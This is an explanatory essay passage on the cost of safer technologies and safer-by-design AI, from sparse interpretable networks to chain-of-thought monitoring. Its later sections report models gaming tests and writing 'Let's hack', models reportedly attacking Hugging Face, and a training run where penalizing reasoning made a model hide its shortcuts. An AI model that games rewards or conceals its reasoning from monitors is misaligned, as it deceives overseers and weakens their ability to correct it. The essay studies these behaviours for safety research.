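A program written in C, the language behind most operating systems, can read or write memory that does not belong to it. If it tries to read the eleventh item in a list of ten, it may get whatever is stored next in memory. Attackers use such errors to take control of phones and computers, and for years these errors made up about 70 percent of the serious security flaws that Microsoft found in its products. Programmers have had safer languages that prevent these errors for decades.

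In the 1970s, the US Defense Department was paying for software in several hundred languages and dialects. It held a competition to design one reliable language for all of it, and the result, Ada, became a standard in 1983. Before an Ada program uses an item in a list, it checks that the item exists. The department made Ada its general requirement in 1987, and Congress put the rule into law in 1991 for cases where it was cost-effective.

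Ada's early compilers, the programs that turn written code into machine instructions, were slow and expensive, and few programmers knew the language. Many project managers obtained waivers. Even so, by the mid-1990s American weapons contained about 50 million lines of Ada, more than of any other language. But the department had counted on commercial programmers to adopt Ada too and share the cost of its tools, and very few did. *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a National Research Council committee report, recommended keeping the requirement only for weapons and similar software, and only if the department also invested in the tools. In April 1997 the department dropped the requirement altogether.

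Makers of aircraft and railway signals still use Ada, because they have to prove to regulators that their software works and they lose a great deal if it fails. Elsewhere, developers kept using C and its successor C++. The Montreal Protocol covered nearly everyone who made or used CFCs, whereas the Ada mandate bound only one customer, whose share of the software market was shrinking. A government that required safer AI only in its own purchases would face the same limit.

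Rust had no mandate. Graydon Hoare, a programmer at the browser maker Mozilla, began it as a personal project in 2006. Mozilla paid for its development from 2009, and the first stable version came out in 2015. Most earlier memory-safe languages, such as Java, manage memory while a program runs, which slows the program down. Java still spread in business software, where computers had become fast enough for the delay not to matter, but it was unsuitable for the core of an operating system. Rust's compiler does most of the checking before the program runs, so the finished program is about as fast as one in C++. Its main handicap is the time programmers need to learn its strict rules.

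Two other decisions made switching to Rust easier. Rust's developers used LLVM, a set of compiler tools that also serves C and C++, so Rust benefited from years of work that other companies had paid for. They also made it possible to run a Rust component inside a larger C++ program, so companies could write new parts in Rust without replacing the old ones.

Google's Android shows what this gradual approach can do. In 2019, memory errors made up 76 percent of Android's security vulnerabilities. Google then increasingly wrote new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old code alone. The share fell to 24 percent in 2024 and, as Google reported in *Rust in Android: move fast and fix things* (2025), below 20 percent the next year. The share fell quickly because most vulnerabilities are in recent code, as engineers gradually find and fix the older ones.

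Google said in the same report that it had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. That is about 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 for its C and C++ code. Engineers also had to undo changes written in Rust about a quarter as often, and reviewing them took 25 percent less time. Google did not assign languages at random, and its C and C++ code is older, so attackers and researchers have had longer to search it. Those differences could hardly account for a gap of several thousandfold, but they might explain some of the time engineers saved.

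If the savings are real, Rust has a penalty below 1 for this kind of work, and companies would keep choosing it even if they didn't care about security. Rust needed Mozilla's money to reach that point. When Mozilla laid off much of its staff in 2020, including people who worked on Rust, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others were already using the language, and the next year they set up a foundation to support it. Of these cases, Rust is the closest to an example of temporary support that worked and then ended.

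### Lisp machines and the hardware lottery

Governments have also backed AI technologies early. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year program to build computers for logic programming. In this approach, people write down facts and rules, such as which symptoms suggest which disease, and the computer derives conclusions from them. The approach was safety-favoring because a person can check each step, but the ministry backed it to help Japan's computer industry compete. The ministry spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million. The engineers built working machines with hundreds of processors, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them.

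American companies had a similar experience with Lisp, then the main language of AI research. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which both grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sold computers with processors designed to run it. Military research money paid for many early purchases. The machines ran Lisp much faster than ordinary computers, and their hardware checked for some of the errors that Rust now prevents.

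General-purpose chips soon caught up. Suppose a special machine runs Lisp five times as fast as an ordinary one at the same price, and ordinary chips get 50 percent faster each year, about their pace in the late 1980s. The special machine would lose its advantage in four years. A small company could need most of that time to design its next processor, while the makers of ordinary chips spread their costs over far more customers. The market for Lisp machines collapsed around 1987.

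Cheap hardware made the machines obsolete but not the methods, since Lisp and logic programs also run on ordinary computers. Rule-based AI declined partly because specialists had to write and maintain thousands of rules, and the systems failed on cases nobody had foreseen.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described a broader pattern in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins this lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost at first because they need huge numbers of multiplications that can happen at once, and the processors of the 1980s did one step at a time. Graphics chips, made for video games, turned out to be good at doing many multiplications at once. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines to train a network with about a billion parameters.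 A year later, another team trained one of that size on three machines with graphics chips.

Chipmakers now design their products for neural networks, which makes it harder for other approaches to succeed. One of Hooker's examples is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, helped develop. They rely on operations that today's chips and software handle badly, so researchers have struggled to test large versions.

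Counting only the extra operations a safer method needs can therefore understate its training cost. If the method needs three times as many operations but uses only a fifth as much of the chips' capacity, it costs 15 times as much to train. A funder could pay for a special chip, but judging by the Lisp machines, its advantage would not last unless many customers bought it. It is probably cheaper to look for safer methods built from operations that existing chips already do well, much as Rust's developers built on LLVM.

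In the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gives an explanation that relies less on chance. Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built human knowledge of the problem into their systems. This helped for a while, but then progress stalled, and systems that relied on large-scale search or learning overtook the earlier ones as computing became cheaper.

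If Sutton is right, a safer method that depends on people writing rules will fall further behind the dominant method as compute grows. His lesson does not count against a method that learns from data as freely as the dominant one but produces a mechanism people can read.

The lesson is also less clear than its examples suggest. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on massive search, but it ran on hundreds of chips made specially for chess, and experts helped write its rules for judging positions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people still supply a great deal of knowledge when they design a network, for example by building in the fact that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. But Sutton's general claim has held up well since 2019, as language models trained on ever more compute have overtaken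 many specialized systems.

### Comparing the cases

| What was favored | Who paid | Handicap at the start | Ban or mandate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactors | US Navy, then governments and manufacturers | Unclear | None | Became the standard, but costs rose in most countries |
| Substitutes for CFCs | Chemical companies and their customers | Two to five times the price | Treaty with trade restrictions | CFC production and use fell by more than 80 percent in a decade |
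| Ada | US Defense Department | Slow, costly tools and few programmers | Mandate on one buyer, ended in 1997 | Survives where failure is very costly |
| Rust | Mozilla, then larger companies | Little in speed, more in learning time | None | Spreading by companies' own choice |
| Fifth Generation and Lisp machines | Japanese government, US military research and investors | None at first, then a growing one | None | General-purpose computers overtook them |

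The table suggests that a safer substitute needs either a handicap close to zero or a law that covers the whole market. That fits the economic models, but five cases are far too few to establish it. Four yes-or-no factors alone (whether the handicap was large, whether a government paid, whether a law applied and whether the rival was improving quickly) give 16 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most five.

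They are also famous cases, and people remember spectacular successes and failures. Someone who picked the internet and satellite navigation, which both began with American military money, could conclude that early government support nearly always works, while someone who picked the Concorde airliner and America's synthetic-fuel program of the 1980s could conclude that it never does. A fairer test would start from a complete list, such as every technology that a government funded in 1980 because it was safer than an existing one, and record how many were still in use 20 years after the funding stopped.

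## What safer-by-design AI costs as it is scaled up

History is only a rough guide to how large a handicap a safer technology can overcome, but researchers can measure the handicap of a safer AI method directly. Few have done so, mostly with small networks, and several tested only one network size, so their results don't show how the handicap changes with scale.

### Removing most of a network's connections

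A neural network contains units called neurons, each of which combines numbers from other parts of the network and passes on a result. Most of a network's parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another. In an ordinary "dense" network, nearly every weight is nonzero, so tracing a single calculation soon means following thousands of connections.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks on Python code while limiting the number of connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually tightening the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

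To test whether people could understand the resulting network, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its answers. The remaining parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks with similar prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark, and a later part of the network copies this second signal to the place where the quotation ends.

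Reading a circuit can reveal a model's mistakes in advance. One circuit tracks nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and lead to a wrong answer. It did, and long lists also caused errors in dense networks of similar ability. But each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day of a researcher's time, and they had picked those three because they looked simple.

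The sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of comparable capability, both to train and to run. At the growth in compute assumed earlier, needing 1,000 times as much means a delay of nearly five years. Part of the problem is hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on everything else, and the scattered weights of a sparse network don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues argue that even a specially designed chip would not close the gap, because it would need extra wiring to route each weight separately. They see room for better training methods but think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the leading models.

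Nobody knows whether this penalty grows with scale, because the team did not report it at a series of sizes. Widening a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both its performance and its readability. However, the team could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and training on more text generally made the circuits larger. The penalty for keeping a network readable may therefore rise with scale. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) listed the same two obstacles, size and cost.

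OpenAI's researchers would like to build readable networks up to the level of GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, and use them to learn what to look for in stronger ones. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. At the prices used earlier, that training would cost about $440,000 in chip time. A sparse, readable version that needed 100 to 1,000 times as much chip time would cost $44 million to $440 million.

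Later work has done more to increase the benefits of safer-by-design AI than to reduce its drawbacks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is far from true in dense networks.

### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons can be active at once, without restricting the weights. Their network has five layers and was trained on children's stories. In each layer, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons pass anything on. To measure readability, they had a language model describe 100 neurons from the passages that activated each one most, then use the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate them. Its predictions were right 87 percent of the time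 for the sparse network and 61 percent for a dense network that predicts text equally well. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

To match the dense network, the sparse one needed eight times as many neurons per layer. Excluding the final step that picks a word, it takes roughly three to six times as much computation to run, depending on whether the software skips the inactive neurons. This is far below 100 times, but all 35 networks in the study had the same depth and training text, so the study doesn't establish how the ratio changes in larger models. Its formula for prediction error suggests that the ratio might hold steady, because cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width, whatever the starting width. At the greatest width, though, 23 percent of the neurons never became active, so part of the extra width was wasted.

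In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did not train models from scratch but trained finished ones a little further to use fewer attention links, which carry information from one word to another. OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44 percent of its links, and its prediction error rose from 2.25 to 2.29. On the scaling curve used earlier, with an irreducible error of about 1.7, that is a penalty of roughly 1.6. The same calculation gives about 1.1 for the much smaller GPT-2. The team decided beforehand how much extra error to allow in each model, so the difference is not evidence that the penalty grows with scale. The resulting circuits have up to 100 times fewer links, but the neurons are no easier to interpret.

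### Models built around concepts

The company Guide Labs has tested a readable design at a much larger size. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Just before choosing a word, the model has to express its result as a sum of contributions from concepts. Software labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, and the model develops about three times as many unlabelled ones during training. Because the contributions add up, a user can see how much each concept contributed to the choice of a particular word, and can strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes.

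Earlier designs of this kind often lost accuracy. They could discard useful information that no concept on the list captured, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026). Steerling keeps such information in unlabelled concepts and in a remainder that belongs to no concept, so it is less readable than it first appears. Concepts account for 88 percent of the strength of its predictions, but that figure includes the unlabelled ones. The part of the network that detects concepts is also as opaque as an ordinary network. Doctors using such a model might see that the concept of infection raised a patient's risk score, but not how the model detected an infection.

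Madsen and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far of how a penalty changes with scale. They trained models with and without concepts across three orders of magnitude of compute, and concluded that the concepts add a small, fixed cost that does not grow. Their fitted curves are even more favorable. For models that write from left to right, prediction error fell in proportion to C^−0.060 without concepts and C^−0.070 with them, so

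penalty ∝ C^(0.060/0.070 − 1) ≈ C^−0.14

Each tenfold increase in compute would then cut the penalty by 28 percent. For models that fill in hidden words, as Steerling does, the cut would be about 45 percent. Madsen and colleagues do not believe the curves are that steep. Every model has the same list of concepts, which takes up 89 percent of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter main network but only 4 percent in Steerling. The smallest models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the improvement with size look unusually fast. The evidence suggests that the penalty is not growing over this range, but it does not suggest that the penalty would keep shrinking.

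Guide Labs did not train an ordinary model of Steerling's size on the same text, so the penalty at 8 billion parameters is unknown. Steerling's main training run took about 161,000 hours of chip time, so the missing comparison would cost roughly $320,000 at $2 an hour. Madsen and colleagues instead compared it with models from other developers:

| Model | Average of seven tests | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
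|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Steerling scores about 11 percent below the average of the other six models, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Some of the gap must come from this difference in compute, and differences in training data matter too. Steerling beats Llama 2 only because of its score in school mathematics, which Guide Labs added to the training text late on, and it does slightly worse on the other six tests combined. The table shows that a concept-based model can be useful at this size, but it is a poor measure of how much the concept-based design reduces performance.

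### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop a safer kind of AI that differs from today's mainly in what it is trained to do. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that developers train current models to please people, which rewards the models for the effects of their answers and can lead to flattery and unintended goals. The core of Scientist AI is a "Predictor" trained only to model the world accurately and neutrally, not to act or hold a conversation. Bengio has proposed using such a system as a guardrail that would estimate how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk were too high.

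So far, the program has produced more theory than measurement. In July 2026 it released a mathematical safety case, summarized in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), for a predictor that makes honest forecasts without pursuing goals. Such an argument applies to a real network only if training produces one that meets the argument's assumptions. LawZero has also published related research, including work on whether random noise in a model's calculations could signal that it is in training. Later in July, Nvidia donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) called essential for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale. That work had not yet been done, so there were no results from which to calculate the safer design's performance penalty or how it changes with scale.

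The penalty for using a safer design will probably depend on what the AI does. A guardrail has to answer one kind of question about each action, and a company could add it to the AI it already uses. Replacing an AI that writes software or runs errands with a predictor would be much harder, because much of the recent improvement in those abilities came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what its actions achieve. A predictor trained without it would have to gain the same abilities another way.

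### Proofs that AI made cheap

Scaling up the dominant method can also make an older safety method, formal verification, more practical. Formal verification proves that a program has a certain property for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof. Experts have used this method for decades, but rarely, because it takes so much work. Verifying seL4, an operating system core written in fewer than 10,000 lines of C, took 20 person-years. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

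AI has changed this quickly. In an early test that the verification company Galois described in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Anthropic's Claude Code completed many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described a much larger project with the company Theorem. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. According to Anthropic, the proofs for one library for RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

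Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* why writing proofs suits AI. A language model may produce nonsense, but the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again. The AI's mistakes therefore waste compute but don't make the software less safe. Every improvement in the dominant AI method also benefits buyers of verified software, so the extra cost of verification should keep shrinking.

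The formal verification proofs cover ordinary software, including software that AI writes, but not the AI itself. Engineers can define a memory error precisely, but nobody knows how to state "this network will not deceive its users" as a theorem. A person also has to check that the theorem matches what the customer needs. Formal verification is thus mainly a defensive technology, which could leave fewer weaknesses for a hostile AI to exploit. It also gives companies another reason to buy the dominant kind of AI.

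### Readable neurons in ordinary networks

A separate architecture is worth using only if ordinary networks are hard to interpret. For years, most researchers thought they were. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to represent each concept separately packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Gao and colleagues designed their sparse networks partly to prevent this.

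In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. Researchers had based many of their views on InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. In versions with the same size and training data but newer architectural features, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced those features to help deep networks learn, so the networks became easier to interpret as a side effect. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately.

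Other teams have found similar results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can describe a model's calculations about as compactly with neurons as with the features they extract by training a second network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire switched off all but the strongest 8 percent of the neurons they tested in a 35-billion-parameter model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

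Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, so triggers that seem unrelated have the same effect. This casts some doubt on the low readability score that Korznikov and colleagues gave dense networks, since their test relied on descriptions of what activates each neuron. A different test might show a smaller advantage for the sparse design.

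Larger models may still be harder to understand as a whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 38 percent in the smallest model to 22 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so a person or program checking the largest model would have about twenty times as many neurons to read.

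Readable neurons are already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to help an auditor find hidden behaviors in altered models. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually worse than software trained for the purpose. It is less clear whether they can reveal dangers that nobody has seen yet. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that finding such dangers was one of the field's original aims, and that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that Anthropic's own interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks and toward work that should help with safety within 18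 months.

The new findings weaken the case for expensive readable designs. If auditors can already understand most neurons in an ordinary network, few companies would pay even three times as much for a somewhat clearer one. A design that let auditors follow a whole calculation would still offer something that ordinary networks do not.

### How small trials mislead

A small trial can make a method's overhead look prohibitive, as Steerling's concept list shows. A fixed overhead that makes up most of a tiny model may be a trivial part of a large one. A new design also compares worse with established ones when researchers have little experience tuning it, which may have held back the LSTM in large runs.

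The same list could also have made Steerling look too promising. When Madsen and colleagues extended the straight-line trend from their small models to Steerling's size, it predicted an error of 2.25. The actual error was 2.72, which a model on that line would have reached with about a fourteenth of the compute. A curve that allowed for irreducible error predicted 2.61, which was much closer.

Some failures appeared only in the full run. Steerling was trained to fill in hidden words, and in small tests, hiding more of them as training went on had given slightly better results. In the full run, the model's general-knowledge score peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. The labelled and unlabelled concepts also began to overlap late in training. A further 150 billion tokens of training with a revised method largely repaired the damage. Developers of a new method should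 expect to need such repairs, and a penalty calculated only from successful runs leaves them out.

Easy training material can also hide a loss in performance. Limiting a network to eight active neurons per layer may do little harm when it writes children's stories but much more when it proves theorems. None of these experiments tested how a readable design responds to large-scale reinforcement learning, the training stage that has recently mattered most.

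Extrapolating from even an accurate trial can produce large errors. Suppose the measured penalty rises from 10 to 13 between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations. If it keeps rising by the same proportion with each thousandfold increase in operations, it will reach 22 at 10²⁷, a plausible scale for today's largest runs. If it had fallen from 13 to 10 instead, the same extrapolation would give 6. A modest measurement error could easily turn one result into the other.

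### A study that could settle it

The trial described earlier, which compares both kinds of system at several sizes, would need to use the same training text for both and tune them with equal care. Before training the largest pair, the researchers would publish their prediction of the safer system's penalty. They would then train both versions with reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

The study would also have to hold readability constant, because a penalty means little if the safer version becomes opaque as it grows. Researchers could hide a flaw in each system, such as a phrase that makes it give wrong answers, and record how long independent auditors take to find it. The safer version would have to match the ordinary one's performance and still let auditors find the flaw within a fixed time. Auditors of the ordinary version should have the best tools for reading neurons, since companies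 could use those tools instead of adopting the safer design.

At the chip prices used earlier, training one ordinary network at each tenfold step from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1.5 million. Training networks to match these with a safer method would cost another $15 million if the method's penalty were 10, or $150 million if it were 100, before any tuning or reinforcement learning. The largest ordinary network would use only a thousandth of the compute of a 10²⁷ run. But if, in the study, the penalty changed by less than 10 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, and that trend continued, the penalty at 10²⁷ would be at most a third higher than at 10²⁴.

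## Readable reasoning in language models

The readable designs in those experiments mostly needed extra compute, but language models already have a readable feature that needed no subsidy: they write out their reasoning, mostly in ordinary language, before answering a hard question. Developers encouraged this because it produced better answers, so its safety penalty was below 1 from the start. The penalty may not stay below 1, because researchers are working on models that reason without words, and one leading company has begun to use a related technique.

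### How models came to write out their steps

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave language models a few worked examples before each question, so that they would write out their intermediate steps too. They called this chain-of-thought prompting. It raised the score of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, from 18 to 57 percent on GSM8K, the school mathematics test in the Steerling comparison. Models far smaller than 100 billion parameters gained little or nothing. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised an OpenAI model's score on the same test from 10 to 41 percent without any examples, by adding the words "Let's think step by step".

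Companies then used reinforcement learning to make models write longer and more useful reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that results in mid-2023 first made the company confident it could scale up this training.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that written reasoning helps a model by serving as a form of working memory. In a Transformer, the calculation behind each word passes through a fixed series of layers, and a later layer cannot send its result back to an earlier one. A model with 100 layers can therefore do about 100 steps in sequence before it chooses a word. Once the model writes that word, the first layer can take it as input and the calculation can continue. If the model writes 1,000 words, the longest possible sequence grows to about 100,000 steps. Any sufficiently long chain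 of reasoning must therefore pass through the text.

### What the text reveals

For the same reason, people can inspect how a model reached its answer. When a task is too hard to do without writing, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, and models trained on human language usually write it in a form people understand. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning without needing to, but this is less dependable.

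A model's written reasoning can reveal misbehavior surprisingly openly. Korbak and colleagues cite models that exploited a flaw in a test and wrote "Let's hack" while doing so. One reason is that this kind of training rewards only the final result, so making the reasoning look good earns no reward. Developers also read the reasoning to find faulty tests. After several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their reasoning was one of the few ways to piece together what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, cited in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026).

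Written reasoning is still an incomplete record. A model can do part of its reasoning without writing it down, harmless-looking text does not prove the model is harmless, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring written reasoning alongside other protections.

### How readability could disappear

Their paper had 41 authors, including Dafoe, Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They called readable reasoning an opportunity for safety that might be fragile. More reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from ordinary language, since nothing in that training rewards clarity. Developers could also undermine this opportunity by rewarding or penalizing what models write in their reasoning, or by adopting designs that reason internally.

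Google later did the second of these by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly, also affected the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared, fell by 61 percent. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

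Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives a fuller account that makes the result look worse. By the end of training, solutions showed 26 percent more signs of shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the model by its words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

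This was a small run that Google did not use for any product. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop writing about them, although one pair of runs cannot show how large the effect would be in other models. A company gives up little by following Google's policy of not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning, because doing so takes almost no compute.

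Growth in compute is a harder problem. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better before reinforcement learning can also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' ability to control what their written reasoning looks like. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026), reported that leading models had little of this control. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to get harder as models improve.

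The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, found the same trend. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Scale made written reasoning useful and is now making some of it unnecessary. Models may soon use only their internal calculations to solve problems that once took them a page of written reasoning. Harder problems will still require written reasoning, so it will remain a good safeguard if the most dangerous tasks are hard enough to need it, but nobody knows whether they will be.

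### Reasoning in internal states

Writing is also an inefficient way for a network to communicate with itself. At each step, the network has an internal state made of thousands of numbers. It uses them to choose one word, and the next step has to start from that word and the text before it. In reasoning with internal states, also called latent reasoning, the network skips the word and uses the numbers as its next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the general form, which in simpler notation is

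h_t = F(x, e₁, …, e_t)

e_(t+1) = g(h_t)

Here x is the question, F is the network, h_t is its internal state at step t and e is what it passes back to itself. The function g may adjust the state or leave it unchanged. After a set number of steps, the network goes back to writing words and gives its answer.

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits of information. An internal state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much, though a network may use only a small part of that capacity. An internal state can also represent several possible next steps at once, whereas writing a step out usually means choosing one. *MUX* (2026) cites several theoretical papers on this advantage.

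Much of the later research follows two methods. Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, first trains a model on written reasoning steps, then gradually replaces them with internal ones. CODI, which Zhenyi Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, has one model solve problems both with written steps and with internal ones, and trains the internal reasoning to imitate the written reasoning.

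| Method and model | Test | Score with written steps | Score with internal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Coconut, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Logic puzzles (ProsQA) | 77.5% | 97.0% |
| CODI, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44.1% | 43.7% |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 61.6% | 55.6% |

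Coconut used about 8 steps on school mathematics, compared with 25 tokens for written reasoning. It clearly outperformed written reasoning on the logic puzzles, which require searching through many possible paths. CODI nearly matched written reasoning in the smaller model but fell 6 points behind in the larger one. A later refinement, SIM-CoT, beat written reasoning by about 2 points on GPT-2 but trailed it on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Internal reasoning may therefore look best in small trials, as the LSTM did, but the evidence covers too few model sizes to establish this.

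The written reasoning in these tests was also very short. Leading models often write thousands of words about a hard problem, while internal methods typically take about 10 steps, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026). None of these results shows that 10 internal steps can replace thousands of words.

Experiments in 2026 still used models far smaller than the leading ones. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) extended the tests to models with up to 8 billion parameters. *SLPO* (2026) identifies an obstacle that may matter more than size. When a model writes, it chooses each word with a known probability, which reinforcement learning can raise or lower. An internal state is a list of numbers that the network calculates directly, so it has no such probability. Researchers have found ways around this for some designs, but not for the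 simplest form of internal reasoning. Written reasoning therefore has an advantage for now.

### Looped models and the dispute over Astra

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, are closer to commercial use. They still write words, but run some of their layers several times before each one. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Its scores on reasoning tests improved with more loops, until it was doing about as much calculation as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model. Later that year, Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues reported that their looped models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion. But these models run their layers four times, so the larger one does roughly as much calculation per word as an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model. By this comparison, looping saves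 a lot of memory but not much calculation.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used such a technique in its GPT-6 Astra model. Kahn reports that OpenAI loops only part of the network, and that the method can considerably reduce the computing needed for each request. According to *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Pachocki replied that the longest sequence of calculations in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the earlier example, that would mean at most 200 steps before each word instead of 100. Such a model would still have to write out any long reasoning.

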